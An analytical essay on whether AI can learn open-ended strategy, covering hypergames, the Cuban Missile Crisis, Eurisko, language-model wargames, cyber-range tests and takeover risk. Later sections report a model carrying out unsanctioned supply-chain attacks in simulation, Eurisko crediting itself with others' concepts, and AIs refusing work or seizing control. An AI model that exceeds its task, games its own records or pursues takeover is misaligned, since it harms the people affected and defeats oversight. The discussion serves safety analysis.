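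Trencsenyi and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which one player does not know that scissors exists. Paper beats rock and draws with itself, so this player should always choose paper. An opponent who knows about scissors then wins every round. Bennett calls such an outcome *strategic surprise*. They compare the example to Bennett and Malcolm Dando's analysis of the fall of France in 1940, when the main German attack came through the Ardennes forest and caught the Allies unprepared.

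A program trained by self-play on rock-paper-scissors without scissors would learn to always play paper. Its exploitability would be zero in that game, but it would lose every round to an opponent who played scissors. More self-play would only make it choose paper more reliably. Researchers found KataGo's weakness by training an attacker under the same rules of Go. That method would not reveal this program's weakness, because an attacker trained under the same rules could not play scissors.

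A developer could hide different actions from different players during training, so that the program learned to allow for opponents who know of actions it doesn't, perhaps by keeping something in reserve. But every hidden action would come from the developer's own list. Hypergame theory began as a tool for studying conflicts after they had ended, when the analyst already knows what each side missed. An analyst can use it to record that a player overlooked an option, but it includes no method for thinking of the option in time.

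### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers at first concentrated on an air strike. The obvious alternative was to accept the missiles. Six days after he saw the photographs, Kennedy announced a naval blockade. On October 27 his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey if Moscow kept this secret. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba, in return for a public promise that the United States would not invade the island.

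A small model shows how each new option changes the solution. The payoffs are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| The missiles stay | −10 | +5 |
| An air strike without a wider war | 0 | −10 |
| An air strike that leads to war | −100 | −100 |
| Soviet withdrawal with nothing in return | 0 | −8 |
| Soviet withdrawal with the private trade | −1 | −2 |

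Suppose both governments put the chance of a strike leading to war at 5 per cent. A strike is then worth −5 on average to the United States and −14.5 to the Soviet Union. If Kennedy can only strike or accept the missiles, he should strike, because −5 is better than −10.

A blockade stops further shipments but leaves the missiles already on the island. The Soviet government has to choose between withdrawing them and holding out, and if it holds out, Kennedy faces his original choice again. He would strike, but the Soviet leaders do not know his payoffs. If they think he will strike with probability *s*, holding out is worth

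$$-14.5\,s + 5\,(1-s) = 5 - 19.5\,s$$

to them. They prefer to withdraw with nothing in return, at −8, only if *s* is above two-thirds. With the private trade, at −2, they prefer to withdraw if *s* is above 36 per cent. The next table gives the American payoff.

| Soviet estimate of the chance of a strike | Strike or accept | Blockade added | Blockade and private trade added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −5 | −5 | −5 |
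| 50% | −5 | −5 | −1 |
| 80% | −5 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, perfect play in the two-option game is worth −5, while a forgetful player who knows about the trade but offers it only half the time averages −3. No amount of practice in the smaller game can make up for the missing option. The description of each option also matters. If a *public* trade alarmed allies and lost the United States 6 points, it would be worse than a strike, and a list that said only "trade missiles" could lead to the wrong decision.

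Having more options can leave a player worse off. The bottom row assumes that the Soviet leaders do not expect a trade nobody has offered. If they did, they would refuse to withdraw for nothing even at *s* = 80 per cent, and the United States would get −1 instead of 0.

The model leaves out a great deal, including the fact that the missiles were becoming operational during the blockade, which made a later strike riskier. It also leaves out Cuba as a player, although Fidel Castro afterwards refused to admit the inspectors that Washington and Moscow had agreed on. Preferences are uncertain too. In *HYPANT*, a thesis on software for analysing hypergames, Brumley (2003) models the crisis with both a normal and an altered version of Soviet preferences.

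The history also supports the sceptics less than the arithmetic does. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, suggested a blockade on the first day of the discussions. The columnist Walter Lippmann proposed the Turkish trade in print two days before Robert Kennedy's meeting. Informed people could list these options fairly quickly, and today's language models could probably do the same for a new crisis. Judging which options would work was harder. A fixed list of actions can still exclude such options. The models in Payne's nuclear crises, for example, could have carried out a trade like this only if he had put it on their list.

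### Explaining what the other side is doing

The payoff of −2 for the private trade depends on why Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba. He might have wanted to protect the island from invasion, to catch up in nuclear forces, or to gain leverage over West Berlin. If he cared mostly about Cuba, an American promise not to invade was worth a lot to him. If he cared mostly about Berlin, the trade might have been worth −7. He would then have accepted it only if he thought the chance of a strike was above about 62 per cent, and at 50 per cent he would have held out.

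Playing the game more often cannot settle which explanation is right, because each explanation leads to a different game. *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) argues more generally that command in war requires *abduction*, which is reasoning from a piece of evidence to whatever would best explain it, while machine learning relies on *induction*, which is generalising from observed cases. In an example of abduction from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone hears that Tim and Harry, who had fallen out, have just been seen jogging together, and concludes that they are friends again.

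Hunter and Bowen argue that one kind of reasoning cannot replace the other, so more data and computing power will not fix the problem. They call predictions of AI commanders "dangerously wrong", for tactics as well as strategy.

This seems too sweeping. Self-play creates new cases by trying things out, so it does not simply generalise from a record of past ones. Language models also produce explanations readily, and one given the story of Tim and Harry would very likely suggest a reconciliation. It may be drawing on similar stories in its training data, but people draw on experience too.

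A narrower version of the argument holds up better. Training needs a signal that distinguishes good explanations from bad ones, and that signal is scarce in war. A commander usually has to act on an explanation before checking it, and even a victory may not show that the explanation was correct. But this scarcity also limits human commanders, so it does not show that they will always do better than machines.

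Others in the field expect nearly the reverse. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks raises the concern that officers may have to carry out an AI system's "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies". If such systems arrive, their commanders will have their own abductive problem of working out whether a baffling plan reflects insight or a flaw in the simulator.

### Eurisko's fleet

Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, is a hard case for the distinction between framing and solving. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University wrote it to discover useful concepts and rules of thumb. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes how it won a national tournament of the science-fiction wargame Traveller in July 1981. Contestants designed fleets on a budget of a trillion credits. For each ship they weighed some 50 factors, including armour, fuel, engines and weapons,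 under hundreds of pages of rules.

Lenat had never played the game. He gave Eurisko descriptions of 146 concepts, from Acceleration to Meson Gun, each with a numerical worth of up to 1,000. The program designed fleets, simulated battles between them, adjusted the designs and tried again, in a process much like self-play. When the battles showed that armour could easily stop energy guns, the worth of Energy Gun fell from 500 to 100. The program also drew new rules of thumb from patterns in the results, such as a preference for smaller ships.

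After about 10,000 battles, Eurisko settled on a fleet that looked absurd. Most human contestants brought around 20 agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first battle of the tournament, it lost 50 ships, but its opponent lost 19 out of 20. Eurisko's fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit. The idea came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat kept surviving after the rest of its fleet was gone.

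Eurisko searched within the rules rather than framing the conflict, by the definition of framing used here. The rulebook fixed the players, the parts, the budget and the conditions for victory, and the winning fleet was legal. Eurisko did not share the other contestants' narrower idea of what a fleet should look like. In hypergame terms, those contestants perceived fewer options than the rules allowed.

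The German attack through the Ardennes in 1940 is a difficult case for the sceptics. The roads were on French maps, and the attack broke no rule about what an army could do. If many of history's great surprises were like that, a program could produce others by searching a well-described situation more thoroughly than its opponents had, without reframing it. In the Ardennes case, it would still have needed a simulator good enough to show that the tanks could get through.

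Lenat also helped Eurisko. He let it run overnight, then encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes in the morning, and he gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win. Other entrants may have had similar ideas. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of changes for the next season, Housman (1982) notes that, contrary to many people's expectations, "Rocks" armed with nuclear missiles had won tournaments (he uses the plural), while the sleek "Star Destroyers" had not.

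For 1982 the organisers changed the rules substantially and released the final version only about a week before the tournament. Eurisko won again, because many of its rules of thumb still applied. The organisers then told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he withdrew. This threat, which no fleet design could have countered, reframed the contest. The organisers became players with an action that was not in the rulebook, and Lenat no longer wanted to win.

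Another of Eurisko's discoveries is harder to classify. Lenat noticed that a new rule of thumb kept gaining worth although it did nothing useful. It found the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator. Lenat had not thought of this action, but it was possible because the program could edit its own records. The hide-and-seek agents found box surfing in much the same way. Search can find actions outside the designer's frame, but only those the software permits.

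### Reframing as a move in a larger game

A defender of self-play can object that every reframing is a move in some larger game. The second version of the crisis includes Kennedy's blockade, which the first leaves out. The organisers' threat is an ordinary move in a game that lets organisers cancel tournaments. If a game lacks an important action, developers can add it and train again.

In an example from Schelling, two parachutists have landed far apart and need to meet, but each would like the other to do the walking. One announces by radio where he is, says that his transmitter works but his receiver does not, and waits. The other cannot bargain with someone who cannot hear her, so she has to walk the whole way. The announcement changes the game from a negotiation into a choice between walking and not meeting. Yet a theorist can write the announcement down as a move, and self-play would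 probably find it quickly in a simulator that included radios with broken receivers.

The standard reply is that someone first has to list the move. Taken literally, this is a weak reply, because making a list is easy. Suppose an action is any sequence of 50 words from a vocabulary of 20,000. The number of possible actions is

$$20{,}000^{50} \approx 10^{215}$$

Nearly all possible strings of text are gibberish, but they include an instruction to offer the Soviet ambassador a secret trade. A language model can discard the gibberish and suggest a few dozen sensible actions.

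Working out what each action *does* is much harder. In Core War, players can write any program they like, because the computer runs it and shows what happens. No computer can do the same for "offer the ambassador a secret trade", because the effect depends on how the ambassador reports the offer, how Khrushchev interprets the report, and whether the Turkish government or the press finds out. In a simulation, an adjudicator has to make assumptions about all of this, and one that misses why secrecy matters will teach the program being trained that secret and public offers are equivalent.

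The objection is right that no fixed boundary separates framing from solving, but enlarging the game still requires framing. Someone has to understand a new move well enough to score it before self-play can measure how good it is. Framing and solving can also alternate. A planner might solve a rough version of a conflict, find the answer suspicious, and realise that a player or an option is missing. Lenat did a simple form of this when he reviewed Eurisko's results in the mornings.

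### Free-form moves by language models

Language models could take over part of this work if they can suggest useful moves that nobody has listed. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presents Snow Globe, a system that lets models propose unlisted moves. Each player receives the history of the game and the question, "What action or actions do you take in response?" Another instance of the model, acting as umpire, combines the players' plans into a story about what happens next. Adding the instruction "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to make the umpire invent outside events that neither side had planned.

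In one test, the leaders of two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, both wanted a disputed province. The researchers told each leader either to avoid war at all costs (a dove) or to pursue the national goal even if it meant war (a hawk). Each game had one move, which covered a year.

| Leaders | Games with armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| Dove in Azuristan, hawk in Crimsonia | 4 of 20 |
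| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

The difference between one game and four could easily be chance, but the increase to 14 is too large to be chance. Hogan and Brennen contrast this with Lamparth and colleagues' menu-based wargame, where the advisers' characters made little difference. The instructions may explain this contrast more than free-form play does, since telling a leader to accept war nearly decides the outcome.

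The experiment shows that a model can play without a fixed list of moves, but not that it frames a conflict well, because the researchers counted wars and did not assess whether any proposal was original or would have worked. The umpire did not independently test the proposals either, and its most common faults included inventing plans the players had never made. Hogan and Brennen consider some invention essential and argue that the creativity such games need is "hallucination by another name". That is fair for generating ideas, but an umpire that invents freely cannot show which ideas are good.

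Mathematics provides much stronger evidence that AI can invent. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for many years, writes that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" (quoted by her husband in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). The proof uses neither of the two codes she names as familiar, though she suspects that a proof with a more natural code may also exist. Another result is a faster method for multiplying matrices, which takes a completely different approach.

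These constructions are good evidence that AI can do more than rearrange what people have already thought of. But mathematicians had done much of the framing. Subhash Khot had stated the conjecture more than 20 years earlier, so everyone knew what would count as success, and a proof checker called Lean could verify the argument, however strange it looked. An AI system can try thousands of odd constructions when a computer can easily reject the bad ones, but a government can make only a few odd proposals to an adversary, and each failure may change how the adversary interprets the next.

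The proof's correctness also did not depend on anyone understanding or accepting it, whereas Kennedy's offer would have failed if Khrushchev had not understood it. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and Aaronson reports that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs.

Researchers could test framing more directly by briefing a model on real disputes that are too obscure for it to recognise, or whose names and details have been changed. Each briefing would leave out the option that eventually resolved the dispute. The model would give only its three best proposals, because a list of 200 would probably include the right one by accident. Experienced diplomats would work from the same briefings, and historians would judge all the proposals without knowing who had written them. The test could show whether models notice missing options as well as people do, though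 the historians could only estimate whether an untried proposal would have worked.

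## Whether strategically dangerous AI would need self-play

If self-play cannot reproduce open-ended conflict, it may seem that AI will not become a dangerous strategist soon. That conclusion rests on a longer argument:

1. Skill in open-ended conflict takes a great deal of relevant practice.
2. Real conflicts supply very little of it.
3. Self-play cannot make up the shortage.
4. AI will therefore lack this skill for some time, and will be less dangerous as a result.

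Two well-known essays by sceptics each support parts of this argument, though neither makes the whole of it.

### The sceptics' case

Barak and Edelman (2022) accept for the sake of argument that someone might build an AI that can plan over years, but they doubt that it would beat people who have AI helpers. They imagine two rival firms, one staffed entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser can support its advice with reasons that people can check, such as that selling a product at a loss would gain market share. An AI chief executive's plan might have no short explanation, and it might work only if the board followed it blindly to the end.

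They cite the test scores of Swedish men at army entrance as evidence that leadership depends less on processing information than other work does. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while the heads of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above. But in the same data, average scores rise with firm size, from 5.8 for heads of the smallest firms to 6.7 for heads of the largest, so ability may matter somewhat. Differences among people are also weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

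Barak and Edelman come closest to an argument about practice when they discuss reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *q* of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is

$$(1-q)^H$$

If *q*, the chance of failure at each step, is 5 per cent, 36 per cent of attempts survive 20 steps, but only about one in 28,500 survives 200. A chess program, unlike a government, can return to an earlier position and try something else. Developers can also shorten a simulated task, as researchers did with Generals.io.

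Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), put more weight on how slowly feedback arrives from the real world. They note that self-driving cars improved through a loop much like AlphaZero's, but over more than two decades instead of a few hours, because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of testing. They expect similar limits wherever learning requires experiments on people or organisations, as in economic policy.

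*AI as Normal Technology* also predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests, on the view that people already perform close to the limit chance allows at both. The follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. However, *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly leaves out military AI, so its case does not extend to war without further argument.

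### What a strategist can learn from books

Human strategists experience few real conflicts. A general may command in one or two wars, and a president may face a single nuclear crisis. They also learn from exercises, histories and older colleagues. A language model starts with training on far more writing about war and strategy than any person could read, but it has no direct experience of the events described.

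In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when experience produces judgement that others can trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. They agreed that the situation must contain cues that are reliably related to what happens next, and that people must have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

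Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker, as an activity in which good moves reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing success. They consider long-term political developments close to unpredictable. In Philip Tetlock's long study of such forecasts, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Practice may therefore help a battalion commander choose where to cross a river without helping a minister predict a rival state's politics ten years ahead.

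This makes the claim about practice ambiguous. An AI may well need a lot of practice to become as reliable at strategy as AlphaZero is at chess, but no human strategist is that reliable. To be dangerous, an AI would only have to match opponents who have also had little practice. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* distinguishes expertise, which comes from experience and training, from intelligence, or pure reasoning ability. Where nobody has much expertise, a difference in intelligence might matter more.

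Reading can pass on a skill if someone has managed to write it down. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, but could not at first explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used these findings to create a course for new nurses.

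Before that study, someone who had read every medical textbook would have missed some of the signs and might have got others backwards, but afterward they could have learned them from a page of notes. Strategy probably also includes both knowledge that has been written down and knowledge that hasn't. Commanders explain many of their reasons in memoirs, but a diplomat who can tell when a counterpart is bluffing may not be able to say how, and may never have tried.

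Books also lack feedback on choices nobody made. Training on a history book gives a language model a kind of feedback by correcting its prediction of each word, so the model can learn that Kennedy chose a blockade and that Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. But the book can't be used to correct the model's prediction of what would have happened if Kennedy had ordered an air strike instead.

Hindsight is a subtler problem. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis, so in the tests it could use information that existed only because a doctor already suspected the condition. Histories have a similar flaw,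 because historians know which warning proved correct and give it more space than the dozens that proved false. A model that learned to spot danger from such accounts might do well on other histories but badly on current intelligence reports.

Imagination can replace some practice. Fire commanders learn from fires they have fought and also, Kahneman and Klein suggest, from many more that they have imagined or discussed with colleagues. Business schools similarly rely on case studies to stand in for experience. Collins, in *Expertise*, asks whether case studies can produce real expertise, given how few mergers a manager will see through to a clear result. Fire commanders have an advantage over business students because they can check what they imagined against real fires. A language model can generate as many imaginary wars as its developers will pay for, but it has no real wars of its own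 to check them against.

The claim that strategic skill needs a lot of practice is therefore too strong for ordinary competence. It is more plausible for mastery and for unwritten knowledge of how a particular opponent behaves.

### What an agent can learn on the job

An AI that companies use to negotiate contracts or set prices takes part in real contests and sees some of the results. Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI will gain much from learning on the job. They estimate that a worker reads or hears roughly two million *tokens* (words or parts of words) a year, while a future model might train on a trillion. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take half a million years of work, although they give the figure as five million.

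Their comparison assumes that each copy learns alone. If 100,000 copies each gained a worker's experience and a developer could pool it, they would produce 200 billion tokens a year, a fifth of the trillion. But the developer might not be able to pool it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations may refuse to share sensitive data and that their staff never write down much of what they know, so an AI may have to learn separately in each organisation.

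Running more copies of an AI also cannot make results arrive sooner. A developer could update the system about 500 times in a decade on price negotiations that end within a week, but only twice on mergers that take five years to succeed or fail, however many mergers the copies handle. The merger results would also be correlated, because the same economic conditions would affect all of them. Deployment should therefore improve an AI's bargaining much faster than its long-term strategy.

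The evidence on how well agents do against people is mixed, and much of it concerns old models. Cicero persuaded people in Diplomacy about half as often as people persuaded one another. In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Customers talked it into discounts, it sold some goods below cost, and the shop lost money. Most of the recent negotiation tests set models against other models, so they don't measure whether newer agents do better against people.

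An experiment from the same year counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, though not decisively. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a partner tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded more often than human persuaders who were paid for success, even when it argued for wrong answers, which cost the quiz-takers money. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised persuasion tests with small costs, such as giving up a £20 bonus, because people might behave very differently when asked to do something dangerous.

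Unpredictability does not always favour people either. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared human judgement with simple statistical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63 studies, people in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference. The rules were often wrong, but they detected weak patterns and applied them consistently.

A small edge of this kind is much more useful to someone who can use it repeatedly. A trader who has a 52 per cent chance of winning each even bet has an 89 per cent chance of being ahead after a thousand. An AI could exploit such an edge in markets, insurance or advertising. Finding one requires many similar cases and conditions that do not change too quickly, so it would be much harder in war. A government also seldom gets to make the same decision a thousand times, so it would gain less from any edge it had.

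AI systems can therefore get little practice from real wars and crises, but a good deal from real commerce. The sceptics' conclusion would still hold for war if commercial practice did not transfer to it, and the evidence from games gives only modest reason to expect that kind of transfer.

### Computer security

Computer security is a real conflict that developers can reproduce unusually well. A *cyber range* is a practice network for testing attacks and defences. It can run the same software as a real company's network, and its operators can reset it. A computer can check whether an intruder has reached the target, so developers don't have to invent a payoff for breaking in or have an umpire judge whether it worked.

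In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest range, a simulated company network. The institute had strengthened the network's defences and had not planted a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

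Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in this setting were below about 78 per cent, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be less than one in twenty. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

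Progress was fast even for this field. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an earlier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

Zero Energy was still easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Before releasing the result, AISI had also listed the lack of active defenders and of penalties for setting off alerts as limits of its ranges. A real attacker has to worry that an analyst will notice something odd and disconnect a machine.

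Results from tests on real software and hardware are more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of those in the top category, "Elite".

These results weaken the claim that developers cannot create realistic practice for conflict. They do not show that the models acquired their skill on ranges, because the tests measured only what the models could do. But a developer who wanted to train a model on a range would have a repeatable task and a reliable score. Self-play could add an opponent, with one copy attacking the network and another defending it. The attacker would then have to stay hidden, and the software would still determine who had succeeded.

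Barak and Edelman listed hacking among the fields in which they expected AI to surpass people, so the skill itself would not surprise them. They also hoped that people with AI tools could make important systems much more secure. Zero Energy does not test this hope, because the network could not respond to the attack. A fairer test would run the same attack against a security team with its own AI tools and compare the results with those from an undefended copy of the network.

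A model can qualify as "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against well-defended targets when given "only a high level desired goal". Constantin reports that AISI considers its results consistent with that rating for both models. Such attacks involve strategy in a fairly narrow sense, since someone has already chosen the target and defined success. A range can teach a model how to enter an electricity company's network, but not whether a blackout would make the government negotiate or retaliate, which a strategist would also need to know to win a concession.

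### Danger without superior strategy

An AI that remained a mediocre strategist could still be dangerous because of other advantages. In a simple version of the troop-allocation game Blotto, there are three battlefields, the larger force on each battlefield wins it, and whoever wins two wins the war. A commander with 153 soldiers can put 51 on each battlefield and announce this in advance. An opponent with 100 soldiers would need 102 to match that on two battlefields, so the larger army wins without strategic skill.

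An AI's equivalent of extra soldiers might be money, computing power or access to other people's networks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that the property to worry about is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people should prevent AI systems from gaining too much of it. On this view, an AI's weakness at strategy provides little protection if it already runs the systems a country depends on.

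An AI can also do harm without a grand plan. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust. Similar behaviour on a real network could affect many organisations, even if the model was only trying to finish its task.

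Poor strategic judgement can itself be a source of danger. Deterrence, which Barak and Edelman list among the ways to prevent harmful acts, works only on someone who can foresee the consequences. Suppose an AI would gain 1 from seizing control of a company and lose 10 if it tried and failed. It should try only if its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

$$p - 10(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \frac{10}{11} \approx 0.91$$

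If an attempt's true chance of success is 20 per cent, a good strategist would not make it. An AI that wrongly put the chance at 95 per cent would go ahead and fail four times out of five, possibly doing great damage each time.

Kahneman and Klein describe how such overconfidence arises in people. A professional may be skilled at one part of a job and have no real skill at another, without knowing where the boundary lies. A financial analyst who can judge whether a company will do well may wrongly think this shows whether its shares are underpriced. An AI that excelled at breaking into networks but was poor at predicting governments would have similarly uneven skills. A developer could test whether it was also overconfident by comparing its stated chances of success with its results.

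A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay raised a different objection, that only one of an AI's brilliant plans would have to work. Sceptics would then have to show that every such plan would fail, which is much harder than showing that most would. But failed attempts would warn people, who could shut the system down or strengthen their defences. An AI that could try only once would need good judgement to pick a plan that would work.

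### Strategic competence as a safety measure

Some researchers want AI to become better at strategy. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a sufficiently competent AI might recognise that *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, is too dangerous to attempt yet. The AI could then help people arrange a worldwide pause through advice and persuasion.

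The post contrasts this with proposals for AI systems to refuse such work on their own. Developers would probably treat a refusal as a fault and train it away. They would have less reason to do so if the AI worked openly with people who wanted a pause. The plan depends on systems of roughly human ability having acceptable aims. According to the post, if they do not, being better at strategy would help them take over.

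Poor judgement would also matter more if people relied on AI for decisions of this kind. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a future in which AI systems make the strategic decisions and do nearly all the work of building their successors and managing outside risks. It argues that avoiding this will become increasingly uncompetitive as the systems improve. A well-meaning AI could then cause a disaster, even while trying to prevent one, because it misread a rival country's intentions.

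In several replies to the LessWrong post, commenters question whether competence is what is missing. One points out that many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they cannot coordinate the world. AI systems might manage to do so only because they had gained enough power to take over. The same commenter worries that developers could train systems to underestimate the risks of more capable AI. Another thinks general reasoning ability might be enough for an AI to recommend slowing down, without special training in strategy.

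Another commenter expects strategic competence to improve along with general ability in any case, but thinks that advice rival governments and companies all have good reason to trust would not come by default and would require auditing and new institutions. A different commenter agrees that competence is necessary but fears that it would also speed up the danger, since a moderately misaligned AI that is good at strategy could be worse than one that isn't.

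The shortage of practice is a problem for this plan as well as for an AI that wants to take over. According to the post, high-level strategy gets little or no feedback from reality and depends on human evaluation. The hope is that skill will carry over from lower levels of strategy, which are easier to train. If the sceptics are right that it will not, developers will struggle to build a trustworthy strategic adviser, but they could still build systems that are very good at hacking and poor at judging when an attack would start a war.
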